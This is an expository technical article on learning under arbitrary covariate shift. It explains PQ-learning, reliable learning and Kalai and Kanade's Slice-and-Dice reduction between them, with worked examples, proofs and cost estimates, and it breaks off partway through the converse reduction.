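# Efficient learning under arbitrary covariate shift from learners with one-sided error

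## The two learning problems and the kinds of evidence about them

Covariate shift occurs when a classifier's training and test inputs come from different distributions but the rule that assigns the correct labels stays the same. Here P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and f is the rule, which gives every input in a set X the label 0 or 1. For example, a program trained to spot abnormal lungs on scans made before 2019 faces covariate shift when it is used on scans of COVID-19 patients. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and another in which spammers distort explicit images until a filter lets them through.

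Earlier theory usually assumed that Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for some constant M, so Q could not put much weight where training data were scarce. Goldwasser and colleagues dropped this assumption in their model, PQ-learning, which allows any P and Q. Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a class of functions has an efficient PQ-learner exactly when it has an efficient "reliable" learner, one that makes almost no errors of a chosen kind. Reliable learning is an older problem that involves only one distribution.

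In both models the learner knows a class C of candidate functions, such as all intervals on the line or all halfspaces (classifiers that label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on). PQ-learning also assumes that f belongs to C, which is usually called the "realizable" assumption.

### Why the learner needs test inputs and the right to refuse

Suppose that P puts all its weight on a single point. The training data then determine only the label of that point, while Q may put all its weight on other points, where any answer would be a guess. A learner with a guarantee must therefore be allowed to abstain, written ⊥. A classifier that outputs 0, 1 or ⊥ is called a selective classifier.

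Letting the learner abstain is still not enough. Suppose f is 1 inside some interval on the line and 0 outside it, P is uniform on [0, 1], and every training example has label 0. Choose a very short interval J at random. The training sample probably misses J, so the labels are the same whether f is 0 everywhere or 1 only on J. A learner that never sees Q and must classify nearly all fresh points from P will classify the points in J for most choices of J. If Q lies entirely inside J, then whatever the learner answers there, at least half of its answers are wrong in one of the two cases.

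Unlabelled examples from Q remove the difficulty. The training points divide the line into gaps. If they all have label 0, the target interval must fit inside one gap. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner counts the test points in each gap, rejects those in any gap that holds more than k, and answers 0 on the rest, so it makes at most k errors on the test set. If some training examples have label 1, labels are uncertain only in the two gaps next to the outermost positive examples, and a learner that rejects all test points in both gaps makes no errors.

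Labels for a sample from Q would help even more, but they may be unavailable. For example, a messaging platform may train on public messages but have to classify private ones that nobody is allowed to read.

### PQ-learning and the count of rejections

For a selective classifier h, the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are

err_Q(h) = Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) ≠ f(x) and h(x) ≠ ⊥],

rej_P(h) = Pr_{x∼P}[h(x) = ⊥].

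A PQ-learner for C receives labelled examples (x, f(x)) with x drawn from P, unlabelled examples drawn from Q, and numbers ε and δ. For all distributions P and Q, every f in C and all positive ε and δ, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a selective classifier h with err_Q(h) ≤ ε and rej_P(h) ≤ ε. It must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and, when the inputs have d coordinates, d.

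Kalai and Kanade use this form. Goldwasser and colleagues bounded the sum of the two rates, which changes ε by at most a factor of two. Later work has kept the model. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) splits h into a classifier and a selector and allows separate bounds on error and rejection. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's sequences of actions.

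Either bound alone is trivial to meet, since a classifier that rejects everything makes no errors and one that always answers 0 rejects nothing. The definition counts errors on Q but rejections on P, although a user would presumably care about both on Q. No learner can be guaranteed to reject little of Q, because if P and Q share no points, the right course may be to reject all of Q. The bound on P at least prevents the learner from achieving a low error rate by rejecting the kind of input it trained on.

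It also limits the rejections on Q, to a degree that depends on how far Q has moved. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Let R be the set of points that h rejects. Then

rej_Q(h) = Q(R) = P(R) + (Q(R) − P(R)) ≤ rej_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 when P = Q, so the two rejection rates are equal. It is 1 when P and Q do not overlap, and the bound then gives no information.

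Between these extremes, the bound can be very loose, as an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. A program learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones on 100 species that are equally frequent under P. The test data contain ten equally frequent species, nine old and one new. A mushroom belongs to one of these ten species with probability 1 under Q and 0.09 under P, so TV(P, Q) = 0.91. A classifier that rejects only the new species has rej_P = 0 and rej_Q = 0.1, whereas the bound allows 0.91.

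A finer inequality from the same work explains the gap. The points that h rejects and for which Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) have total probability at most Λ·rej_P(h) under Q, because each is at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P. Each old species in the test data has probability 0.1 under Q and 0.01 under P, so the condition holds for all nine with Λ = 10. If h rejects nothing under P, it therefore rejects none of the old species under Q, however large the total variation distance.

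A PQ-learner can also give accuracy on P with little extra work, by running it with the even mixture of P and Q in place of Q. An error rate of ε/2 on the mixture means an error rate of at most ε on each of P and Q, so the resulting classifier is about as good on the training distribution as an ordinary one and is still protected against Q.

### PAC, agnostic and reliable learning

In the ordinary theory, P and Q are the same and the learner must label every input. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes that some f in C determines every label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output h: X → {0, 1} with error at most ε.

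Agnostic learning does not assume that some function in C fits the labels. The examples (x, y) come from an arbitrary joint distribution D on inputs and labels, and the learner must achieve error within ε of the smallest error that any function in C achieves on D. An empirical risk minimizer (ERM) solves the corresponding problem on a finite sample by finding a function in C that makes the fewest errors on that sample.

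Reliable learning uses the same arbitrary D but separates the two ways of being wrong. A false positive is an answer 1 where the label is 0, and a false negative is an answer 0 where the label is 1:

false⁺(h) = Pr_D[h(x) = 1 and y = 0],

false⁻(h) = Pr_D[h(x) = 0 and y = 1].

One kind of error is often much worse than the other. A spam filter does real harm when it discards a genuine email, while spam in the inbox is a nuisance. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gives the opposite example of a detector for failures in an electric network, where a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

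Let opt₊ be the smallest false⁻(c) among the functions c in C with false⁺(c) = 0, and let opt₋ be the smallest false⁺(c) among those with false⁻(c) = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, a positive reliable learner outputs an h with false⁺(h) ≤ ε and false⁻(h) ≤ opt₊ + ε. A negative reliable learner outputs, with the same probability, an h with false⁻(h) ≤ ε and false⁺(h) ≤ opt₋ + ε. Reliable learning of C means having both learners, each polynomial in the same quantities as before. The constant functions 0 and 1 must belong to C, since otherwise there might be no function without false positives (or without false negatives) to compare h with.

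The agnostic and reliable targets can differ widely, as an invented mailbox of 100 messages shows. Let C consist of the rules "call it spam if it contains at least t suspicious words". In the mailbox, 68 genuine messages contain at most two suspicious words and 2 contain five, while 20 spam messages contain four and 10 contain six. The rule with t = 4 makes two errors, the fewest possible, so an agnostic learner would aim for it. Both errors are genuine messages marked as spam. The rule with t = 6 marks no genuine messages as spam but misses 20 spam messages, and no other rule without false positives does better. Hence opt₊ = 0.20, ten times the agnostic optimum of 0.02, and a positive reliable learner can miss 20 spam messages and still meet its target.

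In difficulty reliable learning lies between the other two models. If some f in C gives every label, then opt₊ = 0, so a positive reliable learner has few errors of either kind and is a PAC learner. In the other direction, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, the work that introduced the model in 2009 (the journal version followed in 2012), turned any agnostic learner into a reliable one by spoiling the labels on purpose. Change each label 1 to 0 with probability 1/2 − ε/4, and leave the zeros alone. On an input whose true label was 1, the answers 1 and 0 are now wrong with probabilities 1/2 − ε/4 and 1/2 + ε/4, so a false negative costs only ε/2 more than the correct answer. A false positive still costs 1. An agnostic learner that comes within ε²/2 of the optimum on the spoiled data therefore satisfies

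false⁺(h) + (ε/2)·false⁻(h) ≤ (ε/2)·opt₊ + ε²/2,

and both requirements of positive reliable learning follow from this line.

The same work covers the case where every error is harmful, as in a medical test where an inconclusive result is better than a wrong one. A "fully reliable" learner may answer ⊥, but it must make almost no errors and answer ⊥ only slightly more often than the best error-free pair of functions from C. It can be built from just a positive reliable learner and a negative reliable learner, each run with accuracy ε/4. It returns the common value of their outputs h₊ and h₋ where they agree and ⊥ where they differ.

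Every false positive of the combined classifier is also a false positive of h₊, and every false negative is also a false negative of h₋, so its total error is at most ε/2. When h₊ and h₋ disagree, one of them is wrong, so the rejection rate is at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most opt₊ + opt₋ + ε. Even the best pair (c₊, c₋) has a rejection rate of at least opt₊ + opt₋, because the pair must reject whenever either classifier is wrong. If c₊ misses a positive, c₋ answers 1 because it has no false negatives, and if c₋ mislabels a negative, c₊ answers 0 because it has no false positives. In the mailbox example, the best pair is t = 6 and t = 4, which leaves the 22 messages with four or five suspicious words undecided and classifies the other 78 correctly.

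Classifiers in the two models output ⊥ for different reasons. A fully reliable classifier rejects points because their labels are noisy, and P and Q are equal. In PQ learning the labels are perfect, and the learner rejects points because the training data provide too little information about them. It is not obvious that the two problems are computationally equivalent, and the proof needs an algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, that uses reliable learners to distinguish Q from P.

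### The ERM-based solution of 2020

Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that PQ-learning is possible with an ERM for C. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier h to the n labelled examples. It then looks for a function c in C that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the n test examples as possible, rejects every point where c and h differ, and repeats the search among the points that remain. It stops when no such c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test sample.

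The true f is always among the candidates, since it agrees with h on the training data. When the search stops, h and f therefore disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test examples, counting only those that h still classifies. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Because no training example falls in a rejected region, new points from P rarely do.

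The search for c is the computationally hard step. Rejectron builds an artificial data set in which each training example appears n + 1 times with the label h(x), and each test example not yet rejected appears once with the opposite label, 1 − h(x). It then chooses as c the function in C with the fewest errors on this set. There may be no function in C that fits all these labels, so the search requires a full ERM even though the original problem had no noise.

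The VC dimension v of a class C is the size of the largest set of points that functions in C can label in all 2^v possible ways. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval labels three points in a row 1, 0, 1. Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. PAC learning needs about v/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and Rejectron needs about v/ε², so sample size was not the obstacle.

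For some classes the square is unavoidable. Let P be uniform over 8n points and Q uniform over k = √(8vn) of them, and let f equal 1 at v unknown points among those k. With probability at least one half, n training examples leave at least half of the k points, and at least half of the ones, unseen. Rejecting the unseen points then gives a rejection rate of at least k/(16n) on P, while answering 0 on them gives an error rate of at least v/(2k) on Q. Both bounds equal √(v/(32n)), and answering 1 is worse. Learning under arbitrary covariate shift therefore requires more data, but the amount remains polynomial.

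Noisy labels can make learning computationally harder. A parity function is 1 when an odd number of bits in some chosen set are 1, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly from perfect labels. With noisy labels, nobody knows an efficient method, and the security of several cryptographic systems depends on there being none. An algorithm that needs an ERM therefore has no known efficient implementation for such a class. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how much weaker a solver could be and still suffice. Kalai and Kanade ask whether PQ-learning is at one extreme, as hard as agnostic learning, or at the other, as easy as PAC learning.

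### What each kind of evidence can show

Rejectron is an oracle reduction, meaning an algorithm for one problem that calls an assumed solver for another and adds only polynomial work. The reduction covers every class C, and it implies that a class with no efficient PQ-learner has no efficient ERM. It does not establish whether a given class has an efficient solver. A polynomial reduction can also require a lot of computation, because it may call the solver many times and need much higher accuracy from it, as with the ε²/2 above.

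An explicit algorithm settles the question for its class without any assumption about solvers. Kalai and Kanade give one for parities. The scope of such a result depends on which training distributions it allows and how the learner gets its labels. For example, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour learn DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs of variables and their negations) with almost no false positives, but only when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can ask for the label of any input. Their result does not cover the harder version, in which P is arbitrary and the examples arrive at random.

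Proving that no efficient algorithm exists is much harder, and for these problems the proofs are conditional. Kalai and Kanade observe that an efficient PQ-learner for conjunctions (plain ANDs) would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which researchers have sought without success since 1984. So if DNF formulas are hard to learn, no efficient algorithm of any kind can PQ-learn conjunctions. The case that agnostic learning is harder than PQ-learning is also conditional, because parities are PQ-learnable but agnostically learning them only seems to be hard.

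Some lower bounds avoid such assumptions by restricting the algorithm instead. A statistical query algorithm has access only to averages over the distribution, each with a small error, rather than to single examples. One such average is how often a given coordinate is positive when the label is 1. For these algorithms, one can often prove outright that a task takes many queries or very accurate answers. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* pairs an algorithm with a bound of this type, which suggests that a running-time factor of d^{Ω(log(1/α))} is the best possible, where α is the bias of the best halfspace. The bound does not prove this for all algorithms. Many standard learning methods fit the restriction, but Gaussian elimination does not, and it learns parities in polynomial time, which no statistical query algorithm can do.

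Experiments show only whether a method works on the inputs tested. They can reveal that a crude version of an algorithm is good enough in practice, or that a constant hidden in a theorem makes the algorithm impractical. They cannot support a claim about every Q, since an experimenter tests only a few. The program tested is also often simpler than the one in the proof. When Goldwasser and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten letters, they replaced the repeated search with a single classifier trained to tell P from Q, and their theorems do not cover that version.

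## How a reliable learner is turned into a selective classifier

A natural way to decide which points to reject is to train a second classifier to distinguish points of Q from points of P, and then reject the points it classifies as coming from Q. This requires no labels on the test data, because the second classifier only needs to be trained on which sample each point came from. If it mistakes a P-point for a Q-point, the learner rejects a point it should have kept, and PQ-learning allows very little of that. Missing a Q-point matters only if the first classifier is wrong on it. So, with "comes from Q" as the label 1, the second classifier should have almost no false positives, and positive reliable learners produce such classifiers.

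The plan fails in this simple form. Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice makes it work by first splitting the inputs into two parts and then looking for differences between P and Q within each part.

### Why the learner must split the inputs

Kalai and Kanade illustrate the problem with four points in the plane, ±u and ±v, for example with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). P is uniform over ±u, Q is uniform over all four points, and C contains the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, plus the two constant functions. The labels of ±u do not determine those of ±v, so the learner must reject ±v, which make up half of Q. It must keep ±u, since each has probability 1/2 under P.

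A line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, unless it passes through them. (This borderline case disappears once each point becomes a small cloud.) Every halfspace in C therefore contains either u or −u, so a learner that used one to mark Q-points would wrongly mark half of P. Only the constant function 0 has no false positives, but it marks nothing, so the learner would reject nothing and might be wrong on half of Q.

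Now suppose the learner has fitted a classifier c to the training data, such as the one that outputs 1 where x₁ + x₂ > 0. Then c(u) = c(v) = 1 and c(−u) = c(−v) = 0. Where c is 0, the halfspace x₁ − x₂ > 0 contains the new point −v but not the old point −u, and where c is 1, the same halfspace contains the old point u but not the new point v. The learner can therefore reject both new points and keep both old ones.

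The halfspace x₁ − x₂ > 0 is itself a possible target, because it agrees with c on ±u and disagrees with c on ±v. Where c = 0, the true f is 1 on every point that c gets wrong and 0 on nearly all the training points, because c is accurate on P. So f, which belongs to C, separates the dangerous Q-points from the P-points in this region, and the whole algorithm relies on this fact. The separation can fail over the whole input space, because f may be 1 on a large share of the training points.

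### The steps of the algorithm

The learner starts by fitting a classifier c to labelled examples from P. A positive reliable learner run with accuracy ε/8 suffices for this step. Because the labels are perfect here, c makes at most ε/8 errors of each kind, so err_P(c) ≤ ε/4. On each input, the final classifier either repeats c's answer or replaces it with ⊥.

Next comes the slicing, into the inputs with c(x) = 0 and those with c(x) = 1. The dicing then treats each part separately, with the parameters

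ε′ = ε/4, δ′ = δ/4, M = (2/ε′)·ln(1/ε′).

On the part where c(x) = 0 it runs as follows.

1. If this part has probability less than ε′ under P, reject all of it and finish. Otherwise let E₁ be the whole part and start with round i = 1.
2. If Q(E_i) ≤ ε′, finish.
3. Set up an artificial distribution D_i. Half of its examples come from P restricted to the part c(x) = 0 and keep their true labels f(x). The other half come from Q restricted to E_i, and all of them get the label 1.
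4. Run the positive reliable learner on D_i with accuracy ε′/(2M) and failure probability δ′/M. Call its output c_i.
5. If c_i answers 1 on less than a fraction ε′/2 of the Q-points in E_i, discard c_i and finish.
6. Otherwise reject every point of E_i on which c_i answers 1, let E_{i+1} be the rest of E_i, and go back to step 2 with the next i.

The procedure treats the part where c(x) = 1 symmetrically. P-points again keep their true labels, Q-points get the label 0, a negative reliable learner replaces the positive one, and the procedure rejects the points on which that learner's output is 0. If C contains the complement 1 − g of each of its functions g, as the class of all halfspaces does for practical purposes, the same learner can be used for both parts, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one problem into the other. The final h rejects a point if either part of the procedure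 rejected it and otherwise outputs c(x).

Step 3 gives the P-points their true labels, even though its aim is to tell P from Q. Kalai and Kanade's informal description labels them all 0, but the formal algorithm uses f. The two versions differ because c may be wrong on a small part of P, where c is 0 and f is 1. If every P-point were labelled 0, f would have a few false positives there. A positive reliable learner only has to compete with functions that have no false positives, so even one such point of positive probability would mean it no longer had to compete with f. With the true labels, f has no false positives on D_i, however many mistakes c makes.

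The repetition in step 6 is necessary because a single function from C may not cover every doubtful region. Let C be the intervals on the line, let P be uniform on [0.4, 0.6], and let all training labels be 0, so that c is 0 everywhere. Suppose that Q puts 50 per cent of its weight to the left of 0.4, 30 per cent to the right of 0.6 and 20 per cent in between. No interval can contain both outer regions without also covering the support of P. The first call to the learner finds the left region, which holds more of Q, but f might be 1 only on the right, where c would then be wrong. A second call finds the right region, and a third finds nothing more.

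### An example with thresholds

Let C contain the functions on [0, 1] that are 0 below some threshold t and 1 from t on. P is uniform on [0, 0.3] ∪ [0.7, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and the true threshold is 0.4. Training points are labeled 0 up to 0.3 and 1 from 0.7, so every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 fits them. Suppose the first step returns c with threshold 0.5. It makes no errors on P but is wrong between 0.4 and 0.5, an interval with probability 0.1 under Q.

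On the part where c = 0, the interval [0, 0.5), the P-points cover [0, 0.3] and have label 0, while the Q-points cover all of [0, 0.5) and have label 1. A threshold below 0.3 would produce false positives. Of the remaining thresholds, 0.3 captures the most Q-points, so the learner outputs a threshold very close to it, and the algorithm rejects the points between 0.3 and 0.5, which are two fifths of the Q-points in this part. In the second round only [0, 0.3] is left, where P and Q are both uniform. Any function that marks a noticeable share of the Q-points would mark the same share of the P-points, so c₂ marks almost nothing and the loop ends.

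On the other part, [0.5, 1], P-points with label 1 fill [0.7, 1], and the algorithm rejects [0.5, 0.7) in the same way. The final classifier outputs 0 up to 0.3 and 1 from 0.7, and rejects points in between. It has err_Q = 0, rej_P = 0 and rej_Q = 0.4. The total variation distance between P and Q is also 0.4, so rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q) holds with equality.

c had classified three quarters of the rejected points correctly, but the training data can't show which ones, because a true threshold of 0.31 or 0.69 would have produced the same data. Still, the learner rejects more points than the definition of PQ-learning requires. With ε = 0.1, a classifier could reject only the points from 0.4 to 0.6, answering 0 below and 1 above. It would reject only 0.2 of Q, and its error rate on Q would be at most 0.1 for any true threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. PQ-learning bounds rejections on P but doesn't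 penalize additional rejections on Q, so Slice-and-Dice isn't designed to avoid them.

On the other hand, it does not reject a point merely for being new. Change P so that its left piece is [0.2, 0.3], and consider a test point at 0.05. No training point lies near it, and a detector of unusual inputs would probably flag it. But a threshold function that is 0 at 0.2 is also 0 at 0.05, so the label is certain. In the algorithm, any threshold that marked 0.05 as a Q-point would also mark the training points above it. If the reliable learner returns a threshold function, the point stays and gets the correct answer 0. (The definition of reliable learning permits outputs from outside C, and a learner that uses this freedom may reject such points too. Neither guarantee suffers.)

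### Why few errors and few rejections remain

The guarantee for the part c(x) = 0 is Lemma 1 of Kalai and Kanade. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the dicing of this part produces a classifier h with

rej_P(h) ≤ ε′ + err_P(c) and Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1] ≤ ε′.

If the part has probability below ε′ under P, h rejects the whole part, and both bounds follow immediately. Otherwise, the proof compares the learner's output with f, assuming that all calls to the learner succeed. There are at most M calls, and each fails with probability at most δ′/M, so this assumption holds with probability at least 1 − δ′.

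Consider how well f itself does on the artificial distribution D_i. Only P-points can have the label 0 there, and they carry the labels f(x), so f has no false positives. Its false negatives are the Q-points where f is 0. Since Q-points make up half of D_i,

opt₊ ≤ false⁻(f) = ½·Pr_Q[f(x) = 0 | E_i].

The learner's output c_i must come within ε′/(2M) of opt₊. Its own false negatives include every Q-point on which it answers 0, and therefore

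½·Pr_Q[c_i(x) = 0 | E_i] ≤ ½·Pr_Q[f(x) = 0 | E_i] + ε′/(2M).

Doubling both sides and passing to the complementary events gives

Pr_Q[c_i(x) = 1 | E_i] ≥ Pr_Q[f(x) = 1 | E_i] − ε′/M.

So in each round c_i marks at least as large a share of the remaining Q-points as f would, up to a tiny error, though not necessarily the same points, as the interval example shows. While f is still 1 on a substantial share of E_i, c_i must therefore mark some points in E_i, and the loop continues.

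Each round can also mark points of P that should be left alone, namely those with f(x) = 0. The false positive rate of c_i on D_i is at most ε′/(2M), and the P-points have weight one half, so c_i wrongly marks at most a fraction ε′/M of the P-points in this part, and therefore at most a fraction ε′/M of all of P.

The number of rounds is limited because every round that rejects anything removes at least a fraction ε′/2 of the Q-points that remained. After k such rounds,

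Q(E_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ε′/2)^k ≤ e^{−kε′/2},

which has fallen to ε′ by the time k reaches (2/ε′)·ln(1/ε′) = M. Step 2 then ends the loop. In total, the rounds reject at most M·(ε′/M) = ε′ of the P-points with f(x) = 0. They may also reject P-points of this part with f(x) = 1, but on those c was wrong, so their probability is at most err_P(c). The sum is the bound on rejections in Lemma 1.

It remains to bound the errors on Q. Let E_j be the set on which h still answers 0 when the loop ends. If the loop ended because Q(E_j) ≤ ε′, the errors there cannot exceed ε′ either. If it ended because c_j marked less than ε′/2 of the remaining Q-points, the inequality that compares c_j with f can be read in the other direction:

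Pr_Q[f(x) = 1 | E_j] ≤ Pr_Q[c_j(x) = 1 | E_j] + ε′/M < ε′/2 + ε′/M ≤ ε′.

The last step needs only M ≥ 2, which holds for every ε′ up to about one half. The learner does not know f, but a failed search shows that f is not 1 on many of the points that h labels 0. Otherwise, a reliable learner would have found a large set to reject.

Theorem 1, which says that every reliably learnable class is PQ-learnable, now follows by adding the bounds for the two parts. Dicing each part leaves at most ε′ = ε/4 errors on Q, false negatives in one part and false positives in the other, for a total of at most ε/2. Each part contributes at most ε′ + err_P(c) ≤ ε/2 rejections on P, for a total of at most ε. The published proof swaps the per-part bounds that Lemma 1 gives, using ε/2 for errors and ε/4 for rejections, but both totals are still at most ε, so the theorem is unaffected. The bound on the rejection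 rate can be tightened to 2ε′ + err_P(c) ≤ 3ε/4, because the mistakes of c in the two parts together amount to err_P(c).

The lemma holds for any c, even one that is very inaccurate on Q. If c were 0 everywhere, the dicing would still remove nearly all the Q-points with f(x) = 1, but it might also reject every positive training example, and the bound on rejections would be ε′ + Pr_P[f(x) = 1]. The accuracy of c on P keeps the rejections down. The comparison on D_i relies on the assumption that f belongs to C. Without it, opt₊ could be large even though many dangerous points remained, so a failed search would not show that few were left.

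### Estimated probabilities and the cost of a run

The algorithm compares exact probabilities with ε′ and ε′/2, but a real learner can only estimate them from samples. Kalai and Kanade leave the repair to standard arguments that change the constants. One such argument could assume that every estimate is within ε′/8 of the truth, and stop the loop when the estimated share of the remaining Q-points that c_i marks is below 3ε′/8. If the loop stops, the true share is below ε′/2, as the proof requires. If it continues, the true share is at least ε′/4, so each round still removes a fixed fraction of Q, half as large as before. Similarly, the learner can compare its estimates of P(c(x) = 0) and Q(E_i) with 7ε′/8 instead of ε′. The number of rounds slightly more than doubles, and each call must be proportionally more accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays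 from its mean, (32/ε′²)·ln(2/η) samples are enough to keep one such estimate within ε′/8 of the truth, except with probability at most η.

Kalai and colleagues had already used a similar loop in 2009 to learn ORs of functions with almost no false positives. Their algorithm ran M rounds at accuracy ε/(2M), each on the inputs that all earlier rounds had classified as 0. It used (2/ε²)·ln(2M/δ) fresh examples to estimate whether enough of those inputs remained to justify another round.

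The learner can draw from P or Q restricted to a region by drawing points until one falls inside, which takes 1/p draws on average if the region has probability p. Limiting this number is one purpose of steps 1 and 2 of the dicing, which end the procedure whenever P(c(x) = 0) or Q(E_i) drops below ε′. Each artificial example therefore takes at most 1/ε′ draws on average.

This bounds only the expected running time, because the number of draws is random. To get a fixed limit, the learner can stop the run after 4/δ times its expected length, which a run exceeds with probability at most δ/4. Learning c and dicing each of the two parts are also allowed a failure probability of δ/4 each, which brings the total to δ. The sampling estimates need a small share of this total too.

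The procedure is polynomial, but it can require many calls to the reliable learner at very fine accuracy. In terms of the original ε, each part needs up to (8/ε)·ln(4/ε) calls, each with accuracy ε²/(64·ln(4/ε)). For ε = 0.1, the dicing runs with ε′ = 0.025, so M = 80·ln 40, or about 295 calls at an accuracy of about 0.00004. For ε = 0.01, each part needs up to about 4,800 calls at an accuracy of about 0.00000026. The two parts cannot both need the maximum number of calls, because they share the probability of Q. For ε = 0.1, if each part starts with half of that probability, each needs at most about 240 calls to bring its share down to 0.025, so the two together need at most about 480.

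Many runs would need far fewer calls. The threshold example takes two for each part, one that finds the doubtful region and one that finds nothing. But the number of calls can't be known in advance, so every call must meet the high accuracy requirement. An event of probability 0.00004 occurs about once in 24,000 examples, so even for thresholds each call needs an artificial sample of at least roughly that size, and each artificial example may take up to 40 draws from P or Q.

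The constants could be improved. The loop stops when c_i marks less than ε′/2 of the remaining Q-points, but the proof would allow a threshold just below ε′, which would nearly halve the upper bound on the number of rounds. The quadratic dependence on ε is harder to avoid in this analysis, because the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/ε and their total rejection rate on P must stay within a fraction of ε.

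The accuracy matters especially if the reliable learner is itself made from an agnostic learner by spoiling labels, because that construction squares the required accuracy and halves the result. For a final ε of 0.1, the required accuracy falls from 0.00004 to about one in a billion. Someone who already has a good agnostic learner would do better to use it directly.

### What the solver has to be able to do

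Rejectron, the older ERM-based algorithm, needs fewer calls than Slice-and-Dice. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee an error rate of at most 2ε* on Q and a rejection rate of at most ε* on P after at most 1/ε* calls. For an error rate of 0.1, that means at most 20 calls, where Slice-and-Dice may need 480. When C is the class of thresholds and δ is 0.05, their theorem requires about 38,000 training examples and the same number of test examples. Slice-and-Dice would use more than ten million artificial examples if it made the maximum number of calls and drew fresh samples in every round. However, each of its calls gives the solver an easier task.

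Rejectron looks for whole classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with the first classifier, c, on many test points. To do this, it gives every test point x the label 1 − c(x). The function f is then right on all the training points but wrong on every test point where it agrees with c. These errors are false negatives where c is 0, since f is also 0 and the artificial label is 1, and false positives where c is 1. Relative to f, the data therefore contain noise of both kinds, and the solver has to find the best compromise between them.

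Slicing separates the two kinds of error. In the part where c is 0, all the false labels are on Q-points that f labels 0, so f makes no false positives. In the other part, f makes no false negatives. A solver that tolerates one-sided noise is therefore enough. Each c_i also has fewer constraints than Rejectron's candidates, which must match both the positive and negative training labels. In the first part, c_i must not label the negative training examples there as positive, but it can take any value where c is 1.

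The two algorithms often end up rejecting the same points. With the thresholds, Rejectron would first find a function such as t = 0.3 or t = 0.7, which fits the training data as well as c does, and reject the points where it differs from c. It would then do the same with the other function. For a class this simple, finding the best function under either kind of noise only requires sorting the points, so the weaker requirement on the solver brings no benefit. The weaker requirement matters for classes such as parities, where noise on both sides seems to make the search hard.

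Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a version of their algorithm that ignores the training labels. They had seen that a single halfspace may be unable to tell test points from training points, so this version searches for two functions in C that agree on the training points and differ on many test points. In the four-point example, the halfspaces x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 form such a pair. They agree on ±u and differ on ±v, so this method needs no slicing. But it requires even more of the solver than Rejectron does, because the solver must find the best function in a larger class, which contains the disagreement region of every pair from C. The method may also reject points unnecessarily, because the two functions need not fit the training labels. Slice-and-Dice uses the labels to fix one member of the pair as c, and searches only for the other in each part.

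Slice-and-Dice needs a solver that is a reliable learner for every distribution, not just Gaussian ones, even if the training distribution P is Gaussian. This is because half of every artificial distribution D_i comes from Q, which may be anything, and the other half is only a slice of P. Rejectron similarly needs its ERM even if P is Gaussian, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, researchers believe that reliable learning of halfspaces without assumptions on the distribution takes time exponential in √d.

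Slice-and-Dice therefore gives an efficient PQ-learner only for classes that have efficient reliable learners. No efficient algorithm can cover more classes because, by the other half of the equivalence, any class with an efficient PQ-learner also has an efficient reliable learner.

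## Problems of the same difficulty: the converse reduction and whole-set rejection

Slice-and-Dice may call a reliable learner hundreds of times to build one selective classifier. The converse reduction, Theorem 2 of Kalai and Kanade, calls a PQ-learner only once. A PQ-learner requires two distributions, P and Q, and noise-free labels, while reliable learning has a single distribution D with noisy labels. The proof splits D by label to obtain P and Q, and removes the noise by withholding the labels of one half.

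### From a selective classifier to a reliable one

The task is to build a positive reliable learner, whose output has almost no false positives and at most opt₊ + ε false negatives. Let P be the distribution of inputs with label 0 under D, and Q the distribution of inputs with label 1. The PQ-learner receives examples from P, labeled 0, as training data and unlabeled examples from Q as test data.

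The PQ-learner's guarantee applies only if some function in C gives all the training labels. Let c\* be a function in C with no false positives and with false⁻(c\*) = opt₊. Then c\* is 0 on the inputs with label 0, so every training example (x, 0) is also an example (x, c\*(x)). The PQ-learner therefore receives exactly the data it would receive if c\* were the true rule f, and its guarantee holds with c\* in place of f. The reduction does not need to find c\*. The labels in D may contradict c\* on many inputs, but all of those inputs belong to Q, whose labels are not given to the PQ-learner.

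The PQ-learner returns a selective classifier h, but a reliable learner must output 0 or 1. The reduction therefore turns h into a classifier g, where g(x) = 0 if h(x) = 0, and g(x) = 1 if h(x) is 1 or ⊥ (a rejection). Each rejection under P becomes a false positive, but h rejects few points of P. All the points of Q have label 1, so rejections there become correct answers, and the reduction needs no limit on them.

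The false positives of g are the inputs with label 0 on which h answers 1 or ⊥, so

false⁺(g) ≤ rej_P(h) + Pr_P[h(x) = 1].

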